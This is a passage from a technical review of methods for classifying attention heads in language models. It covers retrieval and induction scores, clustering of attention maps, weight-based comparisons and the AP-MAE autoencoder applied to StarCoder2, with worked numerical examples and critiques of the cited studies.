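Other papers have reused the test with very different score thresholds. *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) uses 0.5, while *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which translates the needles and questions into other languages, uses 0.01. A count of retrieval heads is therefore hard to interpret unless the threshold is also given.

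An average over many tests also hides changes in which heads are active. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, scored heads separately for every token the model generated. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads met the copying condition at a typical step, but 238 of the 1,024 did so at some point. The heads active at a given step overlapped only partly with the 20 that scored highest on average. The count of 238 is lenient, since one coincidental match is enough to include a head, but the limited overlap suggests that a fixed list misses part of the behaviour.

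The test is also biased, because a head can attend to the needle whatever the question is. In *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that also process sound and video. They corrected for this bias by subtracting the attention a head gives the needle when the question is uninformative. They presented the same answer either in speech or on a banner in the video, and most of the top-scoring 5% of heads were the same for both.

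More seriously, the retrieval score does not measure what a head writes. It records whether the head attended to the token the model then produced, but another head may have done the copying. It also excludes heads that help the model give an answer whose words do not appear in the needle.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, instead measured how much each head's output from the needle raises the logit of the correct answer, compared with its output from the rest of the text. In their example, the model reads about the Eiffel Tower and must answer "Yuki". One head gives the needle an attention weight of 0.30 but contributes nothing to the answer, while another gives it only 0.08 but raises the answer's logit by 1.3. A score based on attention ranks the first head higher.

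A high score under this method does not mean that a head is essential on its own. Gema and colleagues compared their ranking with one from activation patching, which copies a head's activity from one run of the model to another and measures the effect on the output. The top ten heads in the two rankings had only two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore treat their top heads as a circuit that matters as a group, rather than as individually important heads.

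The templates for retrieval and induction can pick out much the same behaviour. In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by how much attention the tokens of a question gave to its answer. They found that the top-ranked heads match tokens, and that in Llama and Mistral models these heads resemble induction heads.

### What the scores miss

A detector finds only the patterns it has templates for. For example, Feucht and colleagues describe heads that copy the meaning of a whole word and attend to its last token. A template for the next token largely misses these heads. Adding templates lets a detector find more patterns, but a match with a broad template explains less about what the head does.

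*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) applied twelve predefined patterns to all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. With attention sinks excluded, these covered 82.7% of the attention. But the largest category, with 18.4%, was attention to content words at least 65 tokens back, which does little to explain why a head attends to them.

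Induction, the best-known template, described very little of the model's attention. The token after the previous occurrence of the current token received 1.7% of the attention outside sinks. Matching the model's internal state in the middle layers instead of the token itself added another 1.7%. The share is small partly because novels seldom repeat long phrases, and attention that matters only occasionally can still be important.

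A label also leaves out most of what a head does. For the median head in Mistral-7B, the best-fitting template covered only 23% of the attention outside sinks. By Oskin's measure, one head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse.

Repeated random tokens exaggerate this specialisation because the repetition is almost the only structure a model can use. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay informed by six months of research at Redwood Research, suggests that some heads do complex work on ordinary text and fall back on induction when the text has no other structure. In a comment on the essay, its author describes the opposite case, heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant context but have low induction scores.

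*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also found a large difference between natural and repeated text when measuring how far each head's behaviour at individual tokens departs from a prediction based on averages. The induction heads ranked in the bottom third of the network's heads on natural text, but four of them showed the largest increases of any heads on repeated text.

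Details of the input can also distort the scores. Olsson and colleagues noticed that some heads that matched prefixes on real text scored unusually low on random tokens when the input had no start marker. One possible reason is that these heads normally use the start marker as an attention sink.

Heads with identical scores can behave differently. When a sequence repeats only once, each token has just one earlier successor to attend to, whereas a word such as "the" has many in ordinary text. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and compared induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One head attended most to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third about equally to all of them. A fourth also attended to the tokens around each successor.

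If the score adds together the attention to all the successors, using more repetitions in the test does not show how a head divides its attention among them. A head that gives 0.9 to the latest of three successors and a head that gives 0.3 to each would both score 0.9. Saanum and Schulz could distinguish the heads only by looking at how they divided their attention. When they scrambled the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to it. They then used three scrambled versions of the phrase in random order, so that the same word had different successors in different versions. Most of the heads preferred the successors from the matching version, and one attended to all versions at first but became selective after three repetitions.

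A head needs more than the current token to choose the right version. The standard test cannot show whether a head also uses the preceding tokens, because in a repeated sequence they usually match as well. Oskin varied the length of the match and found 107 heads in Mistral-7B that responded clearly to a single matching token. In 101 of them, the response was at least 1.5 times as strong for longer matches.

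### Behaviour or mechanism

These results bear on a dispute over what an induction head is. Elhage and colleagues described a mechanism in a two-layer model, in which a previous-token head supplies the information that the induction head matches. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens, because large models are much harder to analyse through their weights. *Some common confusion about induction heads* objects that people often combine the two definitions, taking the evidence that induction heads matter from one and the explanation of how they work from the other.

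The simple mechanism only partly explains induction heads, even in two-layer models. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing an induction head's attention with a rule that attends to the first token and to exact one-token matches. This recovered about 65% of the performance lost when the head was removed. A rule for two-token matches recovered another 10%.

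The same behaviour can also come from a different mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes its position to the induction head, which then attends to the token after that copy. On repeated random sequences, an induction head that works this way can produce the same diagonal and the same score as one that relies on a previous-token head.

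Heads that satisfy the behavioural definition can also have different roles. *Some common confusion about induction heads* cites four heads in GPT-2 small that are in the top 10% for both matching and copying. They belong to a group of heads that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Two of the four promote the name directly, and the other two pass information to later heads.

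The behavioural definition is still the practical one for scanning thousands of heads, and the essay describes the scores as a good starting point. It also notes that a head with the simple mechanism will show the behaviour. But a head may show the behaviour without having that mechanism, so a high score alone cannot establish the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues found that their scores agreed well with measures computed directly from the weights, but they report that check only for small models.

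## Grouping heads without labels

A template score can find only patterns that somebody has already described. With clustering, an algorithm first groups heads with similar attention maps, and a researcher then looks at the groups and tries to name them.

Researchers usually convert each attention map into a list of numbers (features), measure how far apart the heads are on those features, group the heads that lie close together, and inspect examples from each group. Nobody labels the maps, but people still choose the features, the distance measure and often the number of groups.

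In an early version, Clark and colleagues compared BERT's attention maps directly, without using features. For every pair of heads, they added up the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention from each token. They then plotted the heads in two dimensions so that the distances between them matched these sums as closely as possible. Heads with similar behaviours formed clusters, and heads in the same layer often lay close together. Part of that closeness may come from a shared sink, since more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator marker.

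Attention maps can be compared directly only if they come from the same text split into the same tokens, which makes it hard to compare different models. Comparing features of the maps instead removes that restriction.

### Four heads and two features

Suppose a researcher describes four heads by the share of attention they give to the previous token and to the first token:

| Head | Previous token | First token |
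|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The straight-line distance between A and B is √(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.14, and the distance between C and D is 0.22. The closest heads from different pairs, B and D, are 0.64 apart.

With k-means, a widely used algorithm, the researcher chooses the number of groups in advance. Suppose the researcher chooses two, and the algorithm starts with one centre at A and the other at B. C and D are nearer to B than to A, so the first groups are {A} and {B, C, D}. The algorithm then moves each centre to the average of its group, which puts the second centre at (0.33, 0.53). B is now 0.14 from the first centre and 0.50 from the second, so it joins A. After the centres move again, no head changes group and the algorithm stops. A researcher who looked at the maps would probably call {A, B} "previous-token heads"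 and {C, D} "sink heads".

Adding a feature can change this result. Suppose C is an induction head, which attends to the first token when it finds no match in the text. The researcher adds the induction score on repeated random tokens, which is 0.90 for C and 0 for the others. The distance between C and D rises to 0.93, and the best division into two groups becomes {A, B, D} and {C}. D is now grouped with the previous-token heads, A and B, although its behavior has not changed.

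The units of the features also affect the grouping. A feature measured in tokens, such as the average distance a head attends back, can reach the hundreds and outweigh features that range from 0 to 1, so researchers often rescale all features to the same spread.

### Four groups in BERT

Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, applied this procedure to the 384 heads of the larger BERT. They described each head by 21 numbers. Four measure its attention to commas, full stops and BERT's two special markers, one its attention to the current token, and 16 its attention to tokens in successive ranges of distance. They averaged these numbers over 1,000 samples from a question-answering dataset, so each head became a single point. After seeing four clusters on a plot, they ran k-means with four groups.

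| Group | Share of heads | Where the attention goes | Where the heads are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 26% | Distant tokens, with little on special tokens | Mainly early layers |
| Diagonal | 26% | Nearby tokens, with some on special tokens | Almost all layers |
| Dense and vertical | 34% | Distant tokens and special tokens | Mainly middle layers |
| Vertical | 13% | Special tokens | Mainly late layers |

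The groups resemble the shapes that Kovaleva and colleagues had labelled by hand. The features made this likely, because those for distance ranges pick out diagonals and those for special tokens pick out stripes. None of the 21 numbers records whether two tokens match or are grammatically linked, so a head that follows either rule is described by the distances it happens to cover.

The groups also differed in how much the model relied on them, which Guan and colleagues had not built into the features. When they removed all the diagonal heads without retraining the model, accuracy on the question-answering task fell from 82.9% to 4.6%. Removing all the vertical heads, a group about half as large, reduced it only to 81.4%. Keeping the vertical heads but making them spread their attention evenly reduced it to 53.2%. One explanation is that a head adds almost nothing when it attends to a special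 token, but adds unwanted information at every token when its attention is even.

### Stable groups without gaps

To test whether the grouping was stable, Guan and colleagues repeated it ten times, each time fitting the clusters to a random half of the data. In the original BERT, 96.0% of heads stayed in the same group in all ten fits, as did between 94.4% and 96.3% of heads in versions fine-tuned on three tasks.

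High agreement between repeated fits shows that the groups do not depend on one particular sample of heads, but heads can form stable groups even when there are no gaps between them. For example, if 384 heads are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on a single feature and a researcher asks for two groups, k-means cuts the line near 0.5. When each fit uses a random half of the heads, the cut typically moves by about 0.015, and ten fits agree on roughly 95% of the heads. Yet the cut usually separates heads at 0.49 and 0.51, which are almost identical, and leaves heads at 0.51 and 0.99 in the same group.

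The number of groups determines where the cuts fall, and nothing about the heads favours one set of cuts over another. With three groups, the cuts fall near 0.33 and 0.67, and with four, they fall near 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

Four groups on this line would be less stable than two. If each fit used half the heads, ten fits would agree on only about three quarters of the heads. If each fit used all the heads but half the texts, agreement would be almost complete, because averages over 500 texts hardly differ from averages over 1,000. Guan and colleagues do not specify whether they halved the heads or the texts. Their figures are some evidence that heads bunch together if they halved the heads, but very little if they halved the texts.

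Other details of Guan and colleagues' work are consistent with a continuum. Three or five groups also gave stable results, and the researchers preferred four because people could tell the patterns apart. Their largest group, "dense and vertical", is a mixture of two others, as one would expect if heads ranged gradually from dense to vertical and the algorithm divided that range into three groups.

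Guan and colleagues used t-SNE to make the plot that suggested four clusters. This method tries to keep neighbouring points together but can distort larger distances, so a gap on the plot does not establish that the heads form separate groups.

### Choosing the number of groups

Two common criteria make the choice of how many groups to use less dependent on a plot. The elbow method adds up the squared distances from the heads to the centres of their groups. This total falls as the number of groups rises, and reaches zero when every head has its own group. The researcher looks for the bend in the curve, after which extra groups reduce the total only slightly.

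The silhouette score checks whether a head is closer to its own group than to the next one:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here a is the head's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads of the nearest other group. In the two-feature example, head A has a = 0.14 and b = 0.89, so its score is 0.84. A head halfway between two groups scores about 0. The researcher averages the scores over all heads and prefers the number of groups that gives the highest average.

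The criteria can disagree, as they did in *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026). The study examined two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, whose tokens are amino acids instead of words. Proteins often contain a segment twice, sometimes with mutations, and the models can use one copy to predict a hidden amino acid in the other. The researchers first selected the heads that mattered consistently for this task, 149 of 1,152 in ESM-3 and 102 of 648 in ESM-C.

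They looked at the maps by eye and noticed three behaviours. Some heads attend to positions a fixed distance away, some attend to the matching position in the other copy, as induction heads do, and some favour particular amino acids. They then defined features to measure these and other properties, rescaled the features and ran k-means with two to ten groups.

For ESM-3, both criteria favoured three groups. For ESM-C, the elbow was at three, but the silhouette score was highest at two and only slightly lower at three. Pomerants and colleagues kept three because two groups tended to merge the fixed-distance heads with the amino-acid heads. These are the averages for the three groups in ESM-C:

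| Group | Heads | Induction score | Fixed-distance score | Amino-acid bias | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | 62 | 0.026 | 0.987 | 0.035 | 0.086 |
| Amino acid | 28 | 0.041 | 0.751 | 0.083 | 0.292 |
| Induction | 12 | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.040 | 0.759 |

The last column measures how much a head's attention changes when the researchers disrupt one of the two copies. The induction heads are well separated from the other two groups on both this measure and the induction score. The division between those two groups is less certain, because it depends partly on a distinction the researchers had already made by eye.

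Pomerants and colleagues also ran a statistical test and found that every feature's average differed between groups. This is weak support for three groups, because k-means forms groups that differ on its input features. The evenly spread line would also pass such a test if it were cut at 0.5, since the two halves would have averages of 0.25 and 0.75.

Heads within a group can also differ. Of the 43 amino-acid heads in ESM-3, 13 also focused their attention unusually sharply when the attending token was inside a repeated segment. A finer division might have separated these 13 from the rest.

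### Positions instead of groups

Researchers can avoid choosing a number of groups by giving each head a position, called a head embedding, in a space where heads with similar attention maps lie close together. The Attention Motifs project, presented in *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models*, builds these embeddings for heads from several language models.

The project runs the models on varied prompts and collects their attention maps. It then computes handcrafted features for each map, which people define rather than a neural network learning them. After normalising the features, it applies principal component analysis. This method replaces the features with new axes, each a weighted combination of the features, and orders the axes by how much the maps vary along them. Features that rise and fall together largely end up on the same axis, and researchers can drop the axes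 along which the maps barely differ.

Each map is now a point, and each head is a cloud of points, one for every map it produced. The project measures the distance between every pair of clouds and uses those distances to assign each head a position.

Comparing heads by their clouds keeps differences that are lost in averaging. Suppose one head gives 0.9 of its attention to the previous token in computer code and 0.1 in ordinary prose, while another gives it 0.5 in both. On an equal mix of texts, both heads average 0.5, so a method that compares averages could not tell them apart. One way to compare clouds is to measure the average distance points must move to turn one cloud into the other. Here every point must move by 0.4, so the heads are 0.4 apart. Comparing clouds instead of averages matters most for polysemantic heads, which carry out several unrelated behaviours on different inputs.

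Interactive tools let users inspect a head's maps, look for other heads with similar maps and see where known types of head lie in the embedding space. The embeddings can suggest which heads to compare, but the project page gives no numerical results on how reliable those suggestions are, such as how often induction heads from different models land near each other.

### Comparing heads by their weights

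All these methods depend on the texts researchers choose. If none of the texts contains a repetition, an induction head can look like a sink head. Comparing heads by their weights avoids this problem because the weights don't depend on the input text.

The QK circuit of a head is a large matrix, but singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple parts:

$$W_Q^{\top}W_K=\sum_i \lambda_i\,q_i k_i^{\top},\qquad \text{score}(x,y)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)(k_i\cdot y)$$

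Here x is the vector of the attending token and y is the vector of a token it can attend to. Each part has two directions (the singular vectors qᵢ and kᵢ) and a strength λᵢ. The score leaves out the usual division by √d_k.

Each pair of directions adds to the score its strength multiplied by how far x extends along q and how far y extends along k. If the strength is 5, x extends 2 units along q, and y extends 3 units along k, the pair adds 5 × 2 × 3 = 30. If y does not extend along k at all, the pair adds nothing, however far x extends along q. If both vectors point the opposite way, the minus signs cancel and the pair again adds 30, so a single pair can encode two different matches.

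Cho, Yang and colleagues used this decomposition to describe all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B automatically in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026). They took the three strongest parts of each head's QK and OV circuits and treated the two ends of every direction separately. For each end, they searched five million tokens of text for the strongest matches and had a language model write a description from 16 of them. They then tested the description on 28 examples, 8 of which were matches, and scored how well it predicted which ones matched. The score was F1, which Kovaleva and colleagues had used for their map classifier.

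In one layer 11 head, the method found a q direction described as representing words for festivals (F1 of 0.96) and a matching k direction described as representing months, holidays and seasonal events (F1 of 1.00). In the example text, "pumpkin" attends to "Halloween". Another pair of directions in the same head responds to phrases about places, so the label "holiday head" would be incomplete.

A high F1 does not show that a direction matters, because the same procedure can produce plausible descriptions for random directions, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. Many singular vectors also scored zero. As a further check, the researchers set the strength of the festival pair to zero, and the attention from "pumpkin" weakened. Removing a positive term from a sum always lowers the score, so the check is informative only about which tokens lost attention. In this example, those tokens fitted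 the description.

Cho and colleagues also used the weights to place the heads in a continuous space. To measure the distance between two heads, they compared only the strongest part of each QK circuit:

$$d(h,h')=\lVert \lambda_1 q_1k_1^{\top}-\lambda_1' q_1'k_1'^{\top}\rVert_F$$

The symbol on the right stands for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If heads that are close by this measure do similar things, their attention maps should also be similar. Cho and colleagues tested this by averaging the cosine similarity of the heads' maps over 256 sentences. Heads with closer weights tended to have more similar maps, but the correlation was slight.

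The correlation was statistically significant, but this adds little. The 512 heads form 130,816 pairs, and even a correlation of 0.01 would be significant with that many independent pairs. The pairs are also not independent, since each head appears in 511 of them.

Cho and colleagues suggest that the correlation may be slight because heads in different layers receive vectors that are not well aligned. The distance itself may be another reason. Expanding it gives

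$$d^2=\lambda_1^2+\lambda_1'^2-2\lambda_1\lambda_1'(q_1\cdot q_1')(k_1\cdot k_1')$$

The measure can put weak, unrelated heads closer together than strong heads with identical directions. For example, two heads with unrelated directions and strengths of 1 are about 1.4 apart, while two heads with identical directions and strengths of 5 and 3 are 2 apart. The measure also uses only the strongest pair. Llama models rotate queries and keys according to their positions before comparing them, and the product of the weight matrices leaves out this step. A previous-token head is therefore hard to recognise from these vectors alone.

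The projection kernel, which Yamagiwa and colleagues used to compare heads, takes in many more directions and ignores their strengths. In GPT-2 small, each token vector has 768 entries, but a head's query, key, value and output weights each cover only a 64-dimensional part of that space, a subspace. The kernel measures how much two subspaces overlap:

$$PK(S,S')=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The first angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. A floor and a wall, for example, are two planes that share one line. Their angles are 0° and 90°, so their overlap is 1 + 0 = 1. For two heads in GPT-2 small, the overlap can range from 0 to 64, and it would be about 5.3 for random subspaces.

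To test whether the kernel finds heads that do the same job, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked 10,296 pairs of heads by the overlap between their weights of the same type, such as queries with queries. They counted a pair as correct if both heads belonged to the same known class. The classes came mostly from research on how GPT-2 small completes sentences with the right name. A correct pair ranked above an incorrect one about 81% of the time. The Composition Score, an older weight measure that gives more influence to strong directions, reached 79%.

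That result overstates how well the projection kernel finds similar heads, because few pairs share a class. Only 15 were pairs of induction heads, for instance. The kernel's precision, averaged as the ranking is extended to include more of the correct pairs, was just 4.7%, compared with 1.3% for the Composition Score. Some of the apparent errors may be heads with similar functions that nobody has labelled. The projection kernel also had higher precision in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, at around 3% compared with less than 1% for the Composition Score.

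The kernel can also suggest which heads work together by comparing what an earlier head writes with what a later one reads. In a two-layer model, it gave high values for the outputs of two previous-token heads paired with the keys of the strongest induction head, and low values for the other pairs tested. This fits the two-head mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described.

But an overlap does not show what a head does. In GPT-2 small, one head in layer 4 overlapped strongly with many earlier and later heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues suspected it was an identity head, because such a head could pass information along. They confirmed this by running the model and scoring the head's attention maps against a template.

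## A vision model trained on attention maps

In the clustering studies, people chose the features used to compare heads, so the algorithms could not separate heads by shapes the features did not measure. A neural network can instead learn its own features. Katzy and colleagues trained one, AP-MAE (Attention Pattern Masked Autoencoder), that treats an attention map as a greyscale image. They used it to describe up to 211.2 million maps from one language model, at least 200 times as many as Kovaleva and colleagues had sorted by shape in BERT.

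The maps came from the StarCoder2 code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. Code suits a large scan because a parser can find thousands of comparable places, such as closing brackets, in ordinary files, so nobody has to write test prompts by hand. StarCoder2's developers also disclosed its training data, so the researchers could use Java files the models had not trained on.

### How AP-MAE describes a map

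A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. For attention maps, the procedure has five steps:

1. StarCoder2 reads 256 tokens of Java, and each head produces a map with 256 rows and 256 columns.
2. AP-MAE takes the natural logarithm of every weight and cuts the map into patches of 32 by 32 weights. Of the 64 patches, 28 lie entirely above the diagonal, where the causal mask allows no attention. AP-MAE drops these and keeps the other 36.
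3. It hides half of the remaining patches.
4. An encoder, a transformer with 24 layers, processes the 18 visible patches. A decoder with eight layers then predicts the 18 hidden ones, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the error.
5. After training, the researchers need only the encoder. Along with the patches, it processes one extra token that represents no particular part of the map. That token's final vector, a list of 512 numbers, is the map's embedding.

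To continue a diagonal through a hidden patch, the network must represent the diagonal in the visible patches and where it leads. The embedding should therefore carry information about shapes, using far fewer numbers than the 32,896 weights on and below the map's main diagonal. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so maps that look alike to a person won't necessarily have similar embeddings.

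The logarithm keeps attention sinks from dominating the training. Suppose the network measures its errors by their squares, and compare a small mistake on a sink with a tenfold mistake on a faint weight:

| True weight | Predicted weight | Squared error | Squared error of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.000003 | 5.3 |

Without logarithms, the error on the sink counts about 3,000 times as much as the error on the faint weight, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn anything else. Taking logarithms keeps the weights in the same order but makes the error on the faint weight count about 380 times as much as the error on the sink.

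Katzy and colleagues tested this step by training an identical network on unscaled maps. In the example they show, its predictions for the hidden patches were corrupted, while the network trained on log-scaled maps recovered the main structures. The evidence is visual because losses on the two scales are not comparable. The failed reconstruction had the lower loss, 0.0005 compared with 0.0033.

Taking logarithms also makes the difference between weights of 0.00001 and 0.0001 count as much as the difference between 0.01 and 0.1, which is a drawback because the first two weights usually add almost nothing to a head's output. AP-MAE can therefore distinguish maps by structure that is too faint to meaningfully affect the language model's output.

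### Training and computing cost

Katzy and colleagues trained a separate AP-MAE for each size of StarCoder2. They removed a random stretch of 3 to 10 tokens from a Java file, had StarCoder2 fill the gap, and used the attention maps only if its prediction was correct. They took maps from a quarter of the heads in every layer for each input, which let them include more varied code for the same number of maps.

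Training used 72 million maps, in 150,000 batches of 480, and took less than 100 GPU-hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips. The encoder has 101 million parameters and the decoder 25 million, so AP-MAE is much smaller than the language models it is used to analyze. A single A100 could hold AP-MAE and the language model together, with the language model taking most of the memory.

The main scan was larger than the training set. It covered 11 tasks. In nine of them, StarCoder2 had to fill in a particular kind of code:

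- an identifier, such as a variable name;
- a true-or-false value, a string or a number;
- a logical, arithmetic or assignment operator;
- a closing bracket or the end of a line.

The tenth task was to fill a random gap, as in training, and the eleventh used random tokens instead of code. The researchers ran 10,000 inputs per task and this time kept the map from every head:

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Maps per input | Maps from 110,000 inputs |
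|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 30 × 24 | 720 | 79.2 million |
| StarCoder2 7B | 32 × 36 | 1,152 | 126.7 million |
| StarCoder2 15B | 40 × 48 | 1,920 | 211.2 million |

The paper gives a computing time only for training. At the training speed of at least 720,000 maps per GPU-hour, describing all the maps from the largest model would take less than 300 GPU-hours. This estimate is rough because, unlike training, describing maps doesn't use the decoder but runs the encoder on all the patches.

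Working with embeddings also saves storage. At four bytes per number, the 211.2 million maps would fill about 28 terabytes, and their embeddings only 0.43 terabytes.

### Grouping the maps one head at a time

Once each map had an embedding, Katzy and colleagues looked for groups of similar maps. They judged it infeasible to cluster all of a model's maps together, because their method compares embeddings in pairs. The largest model's maps form about 22 quadrillion pairs. Clustering each head's maps separately reduces this to about 12 trillion pairs, across 1,920 heads with about 110,000 maps each.

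For each head, they used UMAP to reduce the embeddings from 512 numbers to 8. UMAP finds the nearest neighbours of each point and then places the points in the smaller space so that neighbours stay close. They then clustered the results with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions separated by sparse ones. Unlike k-means, it does not require the number of clusters in advance.

HDBSCAN starts by giving every point a core distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is large where points are sparse. It then replaces the distance d between two points with the mutual reachability distance:

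$$d_{\text{reach}}(a,b)=\max\big(\text{core}(a),\ \text{core}(b),\ d(a,b)\big)$$

For example, seven points might lie on a line at 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 20, with k set to 2. The points at 3 and 10 have core distances of 2 and lie 7 apart, so their new distance is 7. The point at 20 has a core distance of 9, so its new distance to the point at 12 is 9, although they are only 8 apart. The algorithm joins all the points into a tree using the shortest possible links, which here have lengths 2, 2, 7, 2, 2 and 9.

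HDBSCAN then cuts the links, longest first. Cutting the link of length 9 leaves the point at 20 on its own, and cutting the link of length 7 separates {1, 2, 3} from {10, 11, 12}. These two groups stay intact until the cut-off falls to 2. HDBSCAN keeps groups that persist over a wide range of cut-offs and treats isolated points as outliers. According to the documentation of the hdbscan software library, mutual reachability distances make the groups follow the true density of the data more closely.

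Running HDBSCAN after UMAP can create groups that were not in the original data. UMAP's documentation calls the combination somewhat controversial, because UMAP does not fully preserve density and can split one group into several. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says users can cluster UMAP's output "with care" and recommends HDBSCAN over k-means.

Katzy and colleagues found only a few clusters in most heads of the 3B model and many more in the 7B model, particularly in its later layers. The 15B model had fewer highly varied heads than the 7B model. They suggest that some heads become more specialised as models grow, but the counts do not rise steadily with size. The counts also depend on settings such as the minimum group size for HDBSCAN, which the paper does not report. Repeating the clustering with other settings, or on half of the inputs, would have shown how stable the counts are.

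### Diagonals, stripes and squares

Katzy and colleagues judged the clusters by looking at example maps. Some clusters had vertical stripes, which they compare with the attention to rare words or single letters reported in earlier work. One cluster combined stripes with strong attention near the diagonal, which may mean that the head does more than one thing.

Another cluster had a strong diagonal over the few preceding tokens, with weaker bands further away. The researchers liken it to an induction head, but a head that attends to nearby tokens would also produce the strong diagonal. The outer bands could come from repeated code, in which case induction is plausible. Scoring the head on repeated random tokens would have tested this directly, but the paper reports no such score.

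The most novel finding was a set of squares containing strong diagonals, which appeared at different sizes in different heads. The researchers knew of no earlier report of them. The squares sound similar to the blocks in BERT maps, where tokens attend within their own sentence, and code also has nested segments that could produce such blocks. The paper does not match the squares to lines, brackets or other units of code, so their cause is unknown.

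AP-MAE can recognise some patterns when they move. Five maps from one cluster had diagonals in different positions and of different strengths. But two examples of the square structures, one at each extreme of size and frequency, were in different clusters. Katzy and colleagues attribute this to the masked autoencoder, which represents a whole image instead of breaking it into smaller motifs. A simpler explanation may be that the two examples came from different heads. Each head's maps were clustered separately, so examples from different heads would be in different clusters however similar they were.

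Convolutional networks may suit the search for such motifs because they apply the same small filters everywhere in an image and so can detect a shape wherever it occurs. *Guess or Recall?* gives a similar reason for using them on attention weights. Moving an idiom to another place in a text changes individual weights but preserves the strong attention between its tokens, and adding tokens to a repeated sequence shifts the diagonal in the attention map but leaves it a diagonal.

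Clustering each head separately also limits what the scan can establish about recurrence. Cluster 3 in one head has no connection with cluster 3 in another, so the results do not include a count of how many heads produce squares. An algorithm identifies patterns that recur within a head, but people have to compare pictures to see whether they recur across heads. Averaging the original 512 numbers over each cluster and comparing the averages would partly solve this. Within one model, all heads share an encoder, so those numbers have the same meaning for every head.

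### The test on random tokens

To check whether the patterns depend on the input, Katzy and colleagues drew tokens at random from StarCoder2's vocabulary. The resulting maps had few recognisable structures. One closely resembled the cluster with the strong diagonal, so that shape does not require meaningful code. The squares did not appear, and the researchers suggest that squares may indicate heads "engaging in meaningful computation".

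The absence of squares on random tokens suggests that the squares depend on something in code, but random tokens lack almost everything that distinguishes code from noise, including grammar and indentation, and they repeat far less often. If the squares come from repeated names or brackets, they would disappear on random tokens even if the model made no use of them. Shuffling the tokens of real Java files would help separate these explanations, because it would keep the repetitions but destroy the order.

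The result also rests on a few pictures. The paper does not report what share of each cluster came from random tokens, although the data would have allowed it. About 10,000 of the 110,000 maps from each head came from random tokens, so they should make up about 9% of any cluster unrelated to the input. A cluster of squares with no maps from random tokens would be much stronger evidence than five examples without squares.

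### Using AP-MAE on another model

According to the paper's abstract, AP-MAE works on unseen models "with minimal degradation". To test this, Katzy and colleagues measured how well each AP-MAE reconstructed maps from the other two sizes of StarCoder2. These are the average losses, multiplied by 1,000, with the increase over the AP-MAE trained on that model:

| AP-MAE trained on | Maps from 3B | Maps from 7B | Maps from 15B |
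|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 7.07 | 7.78 (+9%) | 9.53 (+26%) |
| 7B | 7.55 (+7%) | 7.17 | 9.29 (+22%) |
| 15B | 9.57 (+35%) | 10.05 (+40%) | 7.59 |

The increase in loss can fairly be called "minimal" for transfer between the 3B and 7B models, but it is 22% to 40% whenever the 15B model is involved.

The researchers note that the losses are often within one standard deviation of each other. The standard deviations are large, about 2 to 4 on the same scale. But if they measure how much the loss varies between maps, they do not show that the difference in averages is small. An average over many maps can be precise even when individual losses vary widely.

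It is also hard to say how much a 40% increase matters. The paper gives no loss for a simple alternative, such as predicting the average map, and does not test whether an AP-MAE trained on another model would produce the same clusters. All three models belong to one family, so transfer to a different family remains untested.

### Predicting whether the output is correct

Katzy and colleagues next asked whether the clusters contain information about the model's mistakes. They recorded which cluster each head's map belonged to, which gave between 720 and 1,920 labels per input. They then trained CatBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict from these labels whether StarCoder2's next token was correct. They trained a separate classifier for each task except random tokens, where no answer is correct.

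Half of the inputs in each task had correct outputs, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was between 55% and 60% for identifiers, true-or-false values, strings and random gaps. It was highest for the end of a line, at just over 70% in the 15B model. These figures come from ten-fold cross-validation, which tests each classifier on inputs left out of its training, and they varied little between folds.

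The maps therefore carry some information about correctness, but a classifier with 70% accuracy on balanced data would be less useful in practice. Suppose StarCoder2 is right 90% of the time and the classifier correctly labels 70% of both correct and incorrect outputs. Among 100 outputs, the classifier would flag 7 of the 10 mistakes and 27 of the 90 correct answers, so about four in five warnings would be false.

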